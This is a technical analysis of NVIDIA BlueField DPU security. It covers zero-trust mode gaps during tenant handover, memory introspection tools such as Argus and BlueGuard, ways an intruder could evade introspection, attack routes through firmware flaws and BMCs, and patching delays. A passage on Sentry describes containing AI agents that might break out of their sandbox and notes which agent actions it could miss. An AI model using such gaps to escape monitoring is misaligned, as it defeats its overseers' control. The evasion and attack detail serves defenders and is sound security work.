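Suppose an operator has used a server for its own staff, with the card in DPU mode, and now wants to rent it to an outside customer. At 2 p.m. an engineer selects "Restricted" through the card's BMC, which accepts the change. The operator's scripts then wipe the drives, restart the server without cutting the power, and hand it over at 3 p.m.

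At 3 p.m. every restriction is still pending, so the customer, who has root on the host, can use RShim to reinstall the card as if the engineer had done nothing. Using mlxprivhost would have helped only a little. It would have limited firmware flashing immediately but left RShim open, and an image installed through RShim includes its own network firmware.

Power-cycling the server later puts the restrictions into effect, and the BMC then correctly reports that the host is restricted. But any software the customer has already installed on the card starts up again too, because zero-trust mode restricts the host and not the Arm system. Whoever controls the Arm system can even use mlxprivhost to switch the mode off. An operator who discovers after a handover that the restrictions were not in effect should therefore treat the card as compromised and at least reinstall its software through its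 BMC.

The mistake is easy to make with automated handovers. NICo cleans servers between tenants, and NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* lists a forced restart as the standard procedure. Removing all power and reinstalling the firmware are extra manual steps for sites whose policy requires them. NVIDIA does tell operators to verify the card's restricted mode and other lockdown settings before they reuse a server. NICo also power-cycles the host after installing a card's operating system, according to NVIDIA's *DPU Lifecycle Management*, so the gap is most likely to appear when someone changes the mode later or by hand.

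### A check that would find it

The BMC keeps the settings in force separate from the pending ones. In the example, an engineer who looked up both at 3 p.m. would find:

| Setting | In force | Pending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mode | Privileged | Restricted |
| Firmware updates from the host | Enabled | Disabled |
| RShim access from the host | Enabled | Disabled |

A script that reads back only the pending settings gets "Restricted" and passes the server, even if that setting is not yet in force. The check has to read the settings in force after the last power cycle and before the handover.

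Two other obvious checks could mislead. The BMC also has a field for the card's mode, but its only possible values are NIC mode and DPU mode, so it shows "DpuMode" for both a fully locked card and an unlocked one. On the host, NVIDIA's configuration tool marks the mode setting as read-only when the card is in zero-trust mode. But the restricted level can take effect before RShim is disabled, so the mark might appear while RShim is still open.

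A better test is to check from the host, where an attacker would be. Before the handover, the operator can boot the server from its own test image and look for the RShim device among the PCIe devices. If RShim is disabled, the device should be absent. If the device is present, RShim may be open or merely "locked", meaning the device is visible but inaccessible, so the operator has to try to access it to find out which.

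According to NVIDIA, the server's own BMC can lock RShim immediately, without a reset, if the card is set to trust that BMC. The lock lasts only until the next reset, when the stored setting applies again. The card rejects the lock command if the stored setting is already "disabled", so an operator who wants RShim locked until the reset should probably lock it first and then disable it.

NVIDIA's *DPU Configuration* describes how NICo already handles a similar problem with network settings. Each new configuration gets a version number, and NICo treats it as applied only after the card has reported the same number and passed its health checks. For the first 30 seconds after a change, the card reports itself as unhealthy so that NICo does not rely on it too early. Operators could apply the same rule to host restrictions by withholding a server until the settings in force match the ones they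 requested, although a compromised card could send a false report.

### Two meanings of "zero trust"

In security generally, "zero trust" is a principle for designing whole systems. Every user, machine and program must prove its identity and show that it has permission for each request, and it gets only the access it needs. Being inside the building or on the company's network is not enough to get access.

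BlueField's zero-trust mode is much narrower than the general zero-trust principle. It is a group of settings that stop one host from administering one card. It adds no checks on the people and programs that log in to the card's Arm system or its BMC. Because the operator no longer trusts the host, they rely more heavily on the card and the management network, which the general principle would require them to question too.

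NVIDIA also applies the label to larger products. Its *Overview* of NICo calls the system "zero-trust" and lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as its first design principle. NICo therefore monitors servers from outside their operating systems and aims to re-establish trust in a machine each time it changes tenants. This is closer to the general principle than the card's mode is. But a server on a "zero-trust" platform can still have a card that treats the host as trusted, because NICo can also manage servers whose BlueField cards run in NIC mode, according to the NVIDIA glossary. The operator's switches then have to keep the tenants apart.

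Even a fully locked DPU separates tenants on only one of the four networks in NICo's scheme, the Ethernet network that leads to users and storage. Other systems have to separate them on NVLink, the GPUs' Ethernet network and InfiniBand (a fast alternative to Ethernet). A tenant who asks a provider about "zero trust" needs to ask separately about the card's mode and each of these networks.

### What the mode leaves open

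A host in zero-trust mode still needs a data interface to the card to send and receive packets, and that interface can have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that could let a user with access only to a virtual function run code on the card. The flaw's severity score is 9.0 out of 10. None of the five restrictions removes virtual functions, because tenants need them.

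The restrictions also work only if the card's firmware enforces them correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) describes a faulty authorization check in BlueField's management interface that could let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7. An operator who had configured every setting correctly could still be exposed until the firmware was updated.

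The management network also remains a way in. Whoever controls the card's Arm system or BMC can lift the restrictions, and NVIDIA provides no way to stop the Arm system from doing so. The server's own BMC can also change the host's access to RShim if the card trusts it, so a tenant who broke into that BMC from the rented server might be able to restore access that the operator had disabled. NVIDIA lists locking tenants out of the server's management interfaces as a separate security task.

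Zero-trust mode also does not protect the host's traffic and memory from the card. The tenant loses access to the console, logs and counters that might have revealed a problem with the card.

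## How does a DPU watch the host for intruders?

Operators can use a DPU to look for intruders on the host. Software on the DPU reads the host's memory by DMA and works out which programs are running and what they are doing, a technique called introspection. This may still work in zero-trust mode, which stops the host from inspecting the DPU.

Most security software is an "agent" that runs on the machine it protects. An intruder with administrator rights can switch the agent off, or can alter the kernel (the core of the operating system) so that it returns false information to the agent. Malware that hides this way is called a rootkit. Introspection avoids this problem because the card reads the operating system's records directly from the host's memory, without going through the operating system. It can also find malware that never writes a file to disk, which a disk scanner would miss.

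*Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) dates memory introspection to about twenty years earlier. Providers have traditionally run it in the hypervisor beneath their customers' VMs. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the DPU is an obvious place to run it instead.

### Making sense of raw memory

In an early version, NVIDIA's engineers ran Volatility, an open-source memory analysis program, on the Arm cores of a first-generation BlueField. Volatility normally works on a saved copy of a machine's entire memory. According to NVIDIA, software tools can take several minutes to copy 64 GB, while a card with 16 PCIe 4 lanes could read 32 GB a second. The engineers avoided most of the copying by having Volatility fetch only the parts it needed.

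The harder problem is that memory has no labels. Eight bytes could be a number, part of a password or the address of another record, and the bytes themselves don't show which. Researchers call this the "semantic gap". To bridge it, the card needs to know exactly how the host's kernel lays out its records, and that layout changes between kernel versions. With the wrong layout, the card might read half of one field and half of another and treat the result as a process number.

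NVIDIA provides a programming library for this step and sells no separate product for it. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield*, the library needs a "symbol map", which describes the kernel's records, and a list of the physical addresses that hold ordinary memory. The list keeps the card from reading addresses that belong to other devices. The operator creates both files by running a tool on the host and must recreate the symbol map after a kernel update.

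An intruder already on the host at that point could falsify the files. Liu and colleagues deal with a similar problem by assuming that the kernel starts in a known good state and that any compromise comes later. In their threat model, the kernel can then behave in any way, but they still trust the network card and the inspection software.

### From an address to a list of processes

Software on the host uses virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical ones using page tables. DMA reads of raw memory need physical addresses, so the card has to do the conversion itself. On most x86 servers, a virtual address has 48 useful bits, split into four 9-bit numbers and a 12-bit remainder. The first number picks an entry in the top table, which gives the physical location of a second table, and so on through four tables. The last table gives the location of a 4-kilobyte page, and the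 remainder picks a byte within that page. Fetching one value can therefore take five reads, four for the tables and one for the value.

Linux keeps most kernel records at virtual addresses that are a fixed offset from their physical addresses, so a single subtraction is often enough to find the physical address. Some newer servers use a fifth level of page tables, which BlueField does not support, and NVIDIA tells operators to turn it off on the host.

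The card can now find the running processes. Linux keeps a record for each process, and each record holds the address of the next. The card starts at a record called `init_task`, copies the fields it needs, such as the process ID and name, and follows the address to the next record. When it gets back to `init_task`, it has read the whole list.

Each record also points to others, including one that holds the process's credentials. A user ID of zero there means full administrator rights, so if the ID of an ordinary user's program changes to zero, a rootkit may have given it those rights. Another record points to the process's open files, which on Linux include its network connections.

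The card can combine these records to recognise a "reverse shell", a common way to control a hacked server. The attacker makes the server open an outgoing connection and attaches a command line to it, so the attacker's messages arrive as if typed at the server's keyboard. A firewall detects only an outgoing connection, but the card can detect from the host's memory that a process is taking its keyboard input from a remote machine.

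### Comparing memory with what should be there

A list of processes is useful only if the card can tell which entries are wrong. Some checks need no knowledge of the particular server. For example, Linux stores the address of the function that lists running processes for administrators, and Liu and colleagues check whether that address falls within the kernel's own code. If it does not, a rootkit has probably substituted its own function to hide itself from the list.

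Other checks use hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The program in NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* hashes the memory pages that a process should never modify, such as its code, and rechecks them periodically. This can reveal that an intruder has altered a security program while it was running, but it doesn't help with data that legitimately changes all the time.

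Containers make the comparison easier, because every container started from the same image should run the same programs. If a container that serves an AI model starts running a program that was not in the image, either an administrator has made an unplanned change or someone has broken in.

### How fast the card has to look

The DPU checks the host periodically, so it can miss short-lived processes. If it checks once a second and a malicious process runs for a tenth of a second, that process has about a 90% chance of escaping detection.

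Liu and colleagues measured this effect with a rootkit that repeatedly changed a process's credentials and then restored them. Their system, RDMI, uses an ordinary RDMA network card to read the memory and a programmable switch in the same rack to run the checks, so it doesn't need a DPU. At 200 changes a second, RDMI caught every change, while a version controlled by software on another server caught 57%. LibVMI, an established tool that runs in virtualization software, caught about 20% once the rate passed 50 changes a second.

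*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) brought fast introspection to a BlueField-2. It can inspect VMs, the hypervisor beneath them, and bare-metal servers. To cut delays to microseconds, it bypasses the operating system's kernel when reading memory and does other work while a read is in progress. A method called "delta introspection" detects changes faster, presumably by focusing on what has changed since the last check.

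BlueGuard detected changes 4.3 times as fast as earlier work and could monitor tens of VMs at once without slowing the host. It could also cut an infected machine off from the network, and a host locked out of the card can't reverse that. Eight of the paper's nine authors work at NVIDIA, so these are a vendor's tests of its own hardware. The tests also measure speed and don't show what share of real intrusions BlueGuard would catch.

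Some records take much longer to collect than others. *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs* describes a monitor that Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues at the University of South Carolina built with App Shield. It could list processes and kernel modules often, but listing the libraries each process had loaded required going through the processes one by one, which was too slow for continuous monitoring. The monitor runs the slow checks in the background so that they don't hold up the fast ones.

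### What Argus reports

DOCA Argus is NVIDIA's finished product for introspection. It runs on BlueField-3 or later and watches Linux hosts. The operator sets how long it waits between scans. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* divides its messages into events, which record ordinary activity, and alerts, which call for investigation. Some of the alerts are:

| Alert | Severity | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
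| Reverse shell detected | High | A process takes its input from a remote connection |
| Process hidden | High | A process is in a hidden state |
| Foreign binary executed | High | A program was not in the container's original image, or differs from the version that was |
| Shell history cleared | High | Someone has erased the record of typed commands |
| Executable permissions added | Medium | A process can now run code from an area of memory where it previously could not |
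| Excessive data on a TCP connection | Low | A connection has carried more data than the operator's limit |

The last alert is probably the most relevant to the theft of model weights, yet it has the lowest severity. An operator worried about theft should set the limit well below the size of the weights and treat the alert as urgent.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) includes a demonstration. An engineer runs `sleep 100` on the host, a harmless command that waits for 100 seconds. Argus records the new process's ID, parent and full command line, along with a hash of the program file.

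Argus also reports a foreign binary and two foreign libraries, which the service guide classes as three high-severity alerts. These files are Ubuntu's standard `sleep` program and two of its standard system libraries. The command ran outside any container, and the engineer had apparently not given Argus a list of approved programs. Without such a list, an operator could get so many false alarms that a real one would be easy to miss. The demonstration is also an easy test of detection, because a process that sits idle for 100 seconds is easier to catch than most.

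An older edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* claims that Argus does not violate privacy because it takes information only from kernel structures. The current edition omits that claim, and Argus can now report the commands people type into Bash, the usual Linux command line. These commands sometimes include passwords and customer names, so a tenant has reason to ask who receives the reports, especially since the tenant can't see them being collected.

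### The claim of 1,000 times faster detection

When NVIDIA launched Argus in April 2025, it claimed detection "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions", as Evertiq's *NVIDIA brings cybersecurity to every AI factory* (2025) reported. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA changed the comparison to "software-only agentless approaches". NVIDIA didn't name a competing product, a type of attack or a test in either version.

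Argus could be 1,000 times faster than an agentless tool and still miss many short-lived processes. "Agentless" only means that a tool installs nothing on the machine it checks, and such a tool might scan once an hour. Argus would then need to scan only every 3.6 seconds to be 1,000 times faster. Published tests against named or earlier introspection systems found smaller gains. BlueGuard achieved a 4.3-fold gain, and RDMI completed its checks 9 to 58 times as fast as LibVMI.

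### Sentry watches messages instead of memory

NVIDIA announced Sentry, another monitoring system for BlueField-4, in autumn 2026. It is meant to contain AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. A separate program, OpenShell, runs each AI agent in a restricted environment on the host. Sentry provides a second barrier on the DPU in case the AI agent breaks out.

According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry analyses the communication between agents, language models and outside services. The operator's policies determine what each agent may use, and additional AI models can check for unusual behaviour. Sentry is not publicly described as reading host memory, so it seems to work more like a firewall that parses agents' requests, for which it needs access to the unencrypted requests. It would also miss anything an agent does entirely within the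 host, unless another tool reports it.

NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*. That is fast enough to interrupt a large theft of data if Sentry recognises the attempt. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise such attempts.

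### How an intruder could stay hidden

An intruder who controls the host's kernel cannot easily stop the card from reading memory, but can influence what it reads. Even without an intruder, the host keeps running during the read, so the kernel may reuse a record's memory after the card reads the record's address but before it follows that address. Virtualization software can pause a VM to read its memory in a consistent state, though this reduces performance considerably. The card has no comparable way to pause a bare-metal server.

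An attacker can hide more deliberately by switching page tables. A processor register, called CR3 on x86, holds the location of the tables in use. The card can read memory but not registers, so it can't check which tables those are. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker changed the register so that the processor used one set of tables while the outside monitor followed another set that made the system look healthy.

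An intruder could also tamper with the IOMMU, which can redirect a device's requests as well as block them. If the kernel changes the IOMMU's tables, a request for the real process list could return a clean copy from elsewhere in memory. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments with the IOMMU off, so they did not test this attack.

An intruder may also evade Argus by simpler methods. Argus recognises commands only in Bash, so an intruder using a different shell would avoid those reports. Its connection events cover only TCP, not UDP or RDMA, although the embedded switch can still filter that traffic. Argus may also have nothing to compare if an intruder misuses an approved program without starting a new one or changing the approved program's files.

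GPU memory is a larger gap for AI servers because it holds most of a model's weights while the model is running. Argus reports each GPU's hardware model, its activity and which processes use it, but none of its documented alerts covers the contents of GPU memory. If an intruder altered the weights there, Argus might detect the process responsible but not the change itself.

These weaknesses matter more if other security software acts on what Argus finds. NVIDIA's DOCA Vault, which runs on BlueField-4, uses information from Argus to decide which processes may open which files. NVIDIA says Vault keeps enforcing its policies even if the host's operating system is compromised. But Argus identifies those processes from records that the compromised system can rewrite, so an intruder might make a malicious process look like an approved one. SADRA's designers also faced the problem of relying on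 a host to identify its own processes.

### Monitoring against memory protection

Argus needs to read the kernel's records wherever they are in the host's memory. A strict IOMMU prevents this by limiting the card to its packet buffers.

NVIDIA's solution is to relax the IOMMU. The Argus guide tells operators to use "passthrough" mode, in which the IOMMU lets the card use physical addresses directly and no longer confines the card to its buffers. On bare-metal servers, NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* also allows operators to turn the IOMMU off. Even the zero-trust deployment guide puts the host in passthrough mode. BlueGuard also reads host memory from a BlueField card, so a strict IOMMU would obstruct it too.

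Argus only needs to read the host's memory, but passthrough also lets the card write to it, so an attacker who took over the card could change the memory as well as spy on it. On Linux, passthrough generally also applies to the other devices the host's operating system controls, such as storage drives. An IOMMU can allow reading without writing, so a host could in principle let the card read everything but write only to its packet buffers. NVIDIA's instructions don't include such a setup, and it would still let an attacker who controlled the card read encryption keys.

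Liu and colleagues suggest a defence against a tampered IOMMU, but it has a similar drawback. Some cards can mark a request as already translated, so the IOMMU leaves the address unchanged and the card reads the real memory instead of a decoy. For this to work, the host has to trust those marks, including any from a card that an attacker controls.

In a bare-metal rental, the tenant's operating system controls the IOMMU settings. A tenant can stop Argus from reading the host's memory by choosing strict settings, even though NVIDIA advertises Argus as needing no integration with the host. The tenant might do this simply to be protected from the provider's card, but an intruder with administrator rights could make the same change and restart the server. Argus reports when it cannot identify the host's operating system or collect the information it needs. An operator can treat those reports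 as a warning of an intrusion only if its tenants have agreed to let the card read their memory.

Confidential computing prevents the provider's DPU from checking a VM for intruders. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and keeps the key from the provider, so a card that reads the private part of that memory gets no usable data. A tenant might choose this to protect model weights from the provider and from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems, but must then rely on security software inside the VM, where an intruder with administrator rights can tamper with it.

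## How could an attacker get onto the card?

An attacker can reach a BlueField card from a virtual machine (VM), from the host's operating system, or from the management network that administrators use. An attacker in a VM needs a flaw in the card's firmware or software. An attacker on the host may need only administrator rights, since RShim lets the host reinstall the software on a card that the operator has left in its default mode. An attacker on the management network may need only a password.

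NVIDIA disclosed flaws on all three routes onto the card between September 2025 and September 2026. Most of the public evidence consists of short advisories that give the type of flaw, the affected versions and a severity score, with little detail on how hard the flaw would be to exploit.

### From a virtual machine

A VM with its own virtual function (VF) exchanges packets with the card. Its driver also has to send setup commands to the card's firmware through the card's command interface, for instance to create a queue for incoming packets. A tenant normally has administrator rights inside the VM and can replace the driver, so the firmware has to treat every command as possibly hostile.

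On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in this interface, under the public identifiers CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of the first, which describes an "out-of-bounds write", in which crafted input from a user with VF access makes the device write past the end of the memory set aside for that input. If the overwritten bytes include, for example, the address of the next instruction to run, an attacker who controls them may be able to run their own code on the device. INCIBE's entry for the other flaw has the same description, so the two may be similar mistakes in neighbouring code.

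To start, an attacker needs only a VM with a VF on an unpatched card. *PT-2026-54608* (2026), an entry in the database of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, also lists containers with their own VF as a starting point. The flaw is probably harder to reach from a container, because containers normally rely on the host's driver. Still, this is a possible risk of designs such as HardWhale, which gives every container a VF so that the card can check its traffic.

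The attacker's code would presumably run in the card's ConnectX engine and not in the Arm system's Linux. NVIDIA doesn't specify the processor in its record, but the same flaws affect ordinary ConnectX cards, and NVIDIA fixed them in the network firmware that both product lines use. A BlueField-3 SuperNIC with inactive Arm cores is therefore probably vulnerable too. Running code in the engine could be enough for the attacker, because the engine handles every tenant's packets and applies the operator's rules.

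Later in July, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65094, a flaw in BlueField-3's support for virtio-net, a standard type of simulated network card. Most operating systems already include a virtio-net driver, so cloud customers don't need to install NVIDIA's. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026), a VM user with few privileges could trigger the flaw by sending a crafted message. It is a "write-what-where" flaw, meaning the attacker can choose both the data written and the address it goes to. This usually gives more control than an out-of-bounds write, which may reach only the memory just past a buffer.

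Fewer VMs can reach the virtio-net flaw, because the attacker's VM must have a virtio-net device that a BlueField-3 provides. But NVIDIA's virtio-net controller runs as a service on the Arm system, so a successful attack might give the attacker direct access to the card's Linux system.

### What a severity of 9.0 means

All three flaws score 9.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that turns the answers to eight questions into a number. A string of codes called a vector records the answers. The table explains each code in the vector that Lutra Security gives for CVE-2025-23350:

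| Code | Question | Answer for this flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AV:A | Where must the attacker be? | Close by, for instance on the same local network |
| AC:L | Does the attack depend on unusual conditions? | No |
| PR:L | What rights does the attacker need first? | Those of an ordinary user |
| UI:N | Does someone else have to do something, such as open a file? | No |
| S:C | Can the attack affect things outside the flawed component's own area of authority? | Yes, the scope is "changed" |
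| C:H | How badly could it harm confidentiality? | Severely |
| I:H | How badly could it harm integrity, meaning the correctness of data and software? | Severely |
| A:H | How badly could it harm availability? | Severely |

"Scope changed" matters most for isolation. The virtualization software gives a tenant control of one VM and one VF, which the tenant is free to crash or corrupt. If a command sent through that VF lets the tenant run code on the card, the tenant crosses the boundary the card was supposed to enforce and gains power over things nobody granted them, such as other tenants' VFs and the operator's rules. If the scope were unchanged and every other answer the same, the formula would give 8.0 instead of 9.0.

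The code does not show which boundary the attacker crosses or how far they can go afterwards. Positive Technologies says an attack could affect other tenants and disrupt networking and storage. Both are plausible for an attacker who can run code on the card, but the entry doesn't describe anyone doing either.

### From a host with administrator rights

An attacker using either of the two flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in 2025 would start from the host. CVE-2025-23256, a faulty authorization check with a severity score of 8.7, could let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous flaw that NVIDIA fixed in that batch.

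CVE-2025-23299 followed in October 2025. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), this flaw in the management interface could let someone with high-privilege access run arbitrary code. Like the command-interface flaws of July 2026, it is an out-of-bounds write with severe effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Yet Dell rates its impact as medium in *DSA-2026-121* (2026), a security notice for its servers.

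Most of the difference comes from the vector in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), which lists the required privileges as high and the scope as unchanged. This is fair for a company that runs its own servers, because an intruder with root on the host can already do most of the damage the company fears.

The rating of CVE-2025-23299 understates the risk in a bare-metal rental. The tenant gets root as part of the service, and so already has the "high privileges" the attack requires. The provider controls the card and the tenant controls the host, so a tenant who runs code on the card has crossed a security boundary that the score doesn't count. A bare-metal provider should therefore treat the flaw about as seriously as those rated 9.0. Zero-trust mode might make it harder to exploit, but the provider should still update the firmware.

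### Default passwords and management controllers

On the management side, an attacker uses interfaces that the operator needs, and may not have to exploit any flaw.

A BlueField card has a UEFI start-up menu, like the one on a personal computer. According to NVIDIA's *Initial Configuration*, all BlueField platforms ship with the same password for this menu, which the manual prints. The card prompts users to change the password only when they open the menu, which may never happen in a data centre where software installs the cards automatically. NVIDIA strongly recommends that operators change the password on every DPU.

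To use the default password, an attacker must reach the menu through the card's console, over a serial connection or RShim. Once logged in, they can switch the card to NIC mode or turn off the SMMU, the card's equivalent of an IOMMU. The menu also contains secure boot settings.

The card's BMC is a more convenient target because an attacker can reach it over a network. It can reinstall the card's software and switch the card between DPU mode and NIC mode. According to NVIDIA's manual, operators can block the host from switching modes, but they cannot block the card's BMC. The server's own BMC has the same power through a separate command channel. A card in zero-trust mode has some extra protection because NVIDIA does not support switching it to NIC mode until someone lifts the host restrictions.

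BMCs have a poor security record. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, disclosed 123 flaws in BMCs and related products from eight vendors. Most of the disclosure concerns servers in general, but the journalist Sean Michael Kerner reported several findings relevant to DPUs.

One flaw is in OpenBMC, an open-source project that NVIDIA and several other companies use for their BMC firmware. It lets an attacker log in as any user, because OpenBMC can fall back on a default key in its code instead of checking the real password. Kerner names BlueField among the products built on OpenBMC, but doesn't describe a test on a BlueField card. The attack uses IPMI, an older remote management protocol, so a card would be vulnerable only if its BMC ran the faulty code and accepted IPMI logins over the network. Operators can avoid the attack by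 turning IPMI off and using Redfish, the newer standard.

IPMI has an older weakness. A BMC may send a hash of the password before a user logs in, and an attacker can then try to crack it on their own computer. Moore's scans found about 51,000 devices on the public internet that answered IPMI requests, and between 23,000 and 25,000 of them sent such a hash. Kerner advises giving every device its own password, but under NVIDIA's instructions for DPF, all the DPUs share one BMC root password. If those BMCs answered IPMI requests, an attacker who cracked one hash could log in to all of them.

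A bare-metal tenant might also reach the card through the server's BMC. Many servers have an internal channel, called KCS, that lets the host's operating system send commands to the BMC without a password. If an operator has blocked the host from changing the card's mode but left KCS on, a tenant with root could use KCS to attack the server's BMC, and then use the BMC to switch the card to NIC mode. This chain is an inference from how the parts connect, and it would fail if the tenant could not get full control of the BMC. It would also not work directly against a card in zero-trust mode. Even so, an operator has to protect the server's BMC as well as the card's.

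After Moore's disclosures, an attacker could get into roughly one in three BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, up from about 12%. The sample comes from runZero's customers and presumably consists mainly of servers' own BMCs, so it doesn't measure how many DPUs are exposed, but it suggests that an attacker who gets onto a typical management network will find a BMC they can break into.

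### Software that manages many cards

An attacker who takes over the software that manages a fleet doesn't need to attack the cards one by one. NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), also called NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, is one example of this software. NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in it on 22 September 2026, according to *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), a report from the Japanese security news site Security NEXT. The flaws affect versions up to 1.9, and version 2.0 fixes them.

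The most severe flaw, CVE-2026-65113, involves hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys that developers write into a program, so every installation has the same ones. It scores 9.8 on the CVSS scale, which corresponds to an attack that works over any network, needs no account and no help from a user, and severely affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another five flaws are rated high, including a function that doesn't require a login when it should and a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into the system's database queries. The remaining eight are rated medium.

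According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, NICo discovers hardware, validates firmware, installs software on DPUs, isolates networks, and cleans up servers between tenants. Someone with full control of NICo could therefore install their own software on every DPU at a site. They could also put two tenants on the same network, or return a compromised server to the pool of clean ones.

The hard-coded credentials may not give an attacker that much control. NICo has several parts, including a control plane at the data centre and a web interface that NVIDIA describes as "cloud-facing". Credentials for the control plane would be far more useful to an attacker than credentials for a minor internal service. The risk also depends on the site's network, because an attacker might reach the web interface from outside the data centre but would normally need a foothold inside to reach the control plane.

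NICo is open source, so an attacker can compare versions 1.9 and 2.0 to see what NVIDIA changed, and may find the old credentials in the published code. An attacker who finds them might need to do little more than log in. Version 2.1 also strengthens credential management, according to NVIDIA's notes.

A flaw in NICo can undo the protection that comes from locking down each card.

### How many cards each route reaches

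| Route | What the attacker needs first | What one success could give them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command interface | A VM with a VF on an unpatched card | That card |
| Virtio-net | A VM with a virtio-net device on an unpatched BlueField-3 | That card |
| Host | Root on the host, plus a flaw or a card in its default mode | That server's card or cards |
| Card's BMC | Access to the management network, plus a password or a login flaw | That card, or every card with the same BMC password |
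| Fleet software | Network access to NICo, plus a flaw or stolen credentials | Potentially every card at the site |

In a cloud with 1,000 servers and one DPU in each, an attacker who rents VMs that land on 20 of the servers can attack 20 cards directly. To reach the other 980, they must rent many more VMs or find a way to spread from card to card. An attacker who takes over the fleet software might reach all 1,000 at once.

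The order changes if the flaws are ranked by how many machines contain them. The command-interface flaws affect four branches of firmware for both BlueField and ConnectX cards. ConnectX cards are common in ordinary servers, and Dell's notice for CVE-2025-23299, which affects the same product lines, lists nearly 60 server models. Far fewer sites are likely to run NICo, which NVIDIA aims at its cloud partners and other operators of very large AI data centres.

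Severity scores barely reflect this difference. NICo's worst flaw scores 9.8 and the flaws that start from a VM score 9.0, although a successful attack on NICo could affect a thousand times as many cards. CVSS rates a flaw by its effects in a single attack and doesn't measure how many other machines the flawed component controls. The NICo flaw's 9.8 corresponds to an "unchanged" scope, which means the score assumes the flaw affects only resources under the same security authority.

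### Getting the fixes onto the cards

A severity score also stays the same after a fix comes out, so it can't show how many cards are still vulnerable. NVIDIA maintains several branches of its software at once, and each needs its own fix. The table gives the first fixed version in each:

| Branch | CVE-2025-23299 | CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | CVE-2026-65094 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General release | 46.1006 | 46.3008 | 25.10.6 |
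| 2025 long-term support | Not listed | Not listed | 25.10.2 |
| 2024 long-term support | 43.3608 | 43.8002 | 24.10.50 |
| 2023 long-term support | 39.5050 | 39.8002 | 23.10.23 |
| 2022 long-term support | 35.4554 | 35.8002 | Not listed |

The versions in the last column are for the virtio-net software, and the others are for the card's network firmware. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the virtio-net updates to 28 July 2026, the same month NVIDIA disclosed the flaw.

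NVIDIA handled the command-interface flaws differently, fixing them for BlueField-3 more than nine months before it disclosed them. The fix came in version 39.8002, dated 18 September 2025 in the release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). In those notes, NVIDIA mentioned only "security hardening enhancements" and recommended the upgrade. On another page of the notes, it stated that the release included no bug fixes.

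Keeping quiet about the fixes gave operators time to update before attackers knew what to look for, but the release notes gave operators no reason to hurry. Updating a card's firmware usually involves a reset that interrupts the network for every tenant on the server, so a cautious operator might well have put off a release that apparently fixed no bugs.

Operators could also install a newer update and still miss the fix. In its list of long-term support releases, NVIDIA gives 39.5124, from January 2026, as the latest BlueField-3 firmware in the 2023 branch, and doesn't include 39.8002. Version 39.5124 came out four months after 39.8002, but NVIDIA counts every version below 39.8002 as affected in its record of the flaws. An operator who followed that list would apparently have been running vulnerable firmware when NVIDIA disclosed the flaws in July.

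Server manufacturers add further delays and gaps. Dell published its updates for CVE-2025-23299 on 3 March 2026, more than four months after NVIDIA's disclosure. They cover only ConnectX cards, because Dell does not supply updates for BlueField-2 or BlueField-3 and refers customers to NVIDIA. An administrator who relied on Dell's updates could have patched the ConnectX cards and left the DPUs unpatched.

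Some of Dell's customers also got the later fixes without knowing it. Dell's March notice lists ConnectX-7 firmware version 46.3048, which is newer than the 46.3008 needed to fix the command-interface flaws. But the version it lists for ConnectX-5 cards, 35.4554, fixes only the older flaw, so administrators who followed Dell's advice in March could still have had vulnerable ConnectX-5 cards in July.

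The databases that operators use to track flaws can be wrong. The Positive Technologies entry for CVE-2025-23350 gives no fixed version, but NVIDIA's record, published on the same day, lists one for each affected branch.

### Whether anyone is using these flaws

No publicly known attack has used any of the five BlueField flaws. Cyber Security News reported no known exploitation of the virtio-net flaw when NVIDIA disclosed it, and heise reported no attacks using the September 2025 flaws. Exploit Intel reproduces an assessment of CVE-2025-23299 by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA found no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack, but it rated the possible technical impact as "total".

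Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), a copy of NVIDIA's September 2025 notice, includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that predicts how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate is 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800. EPSS is trained partly on attacks that security companies detect on the networks they monitor. An attack by a VM against the card in its own server would not cross those networks, so EPSS might underestimate the risk for flaws like these.

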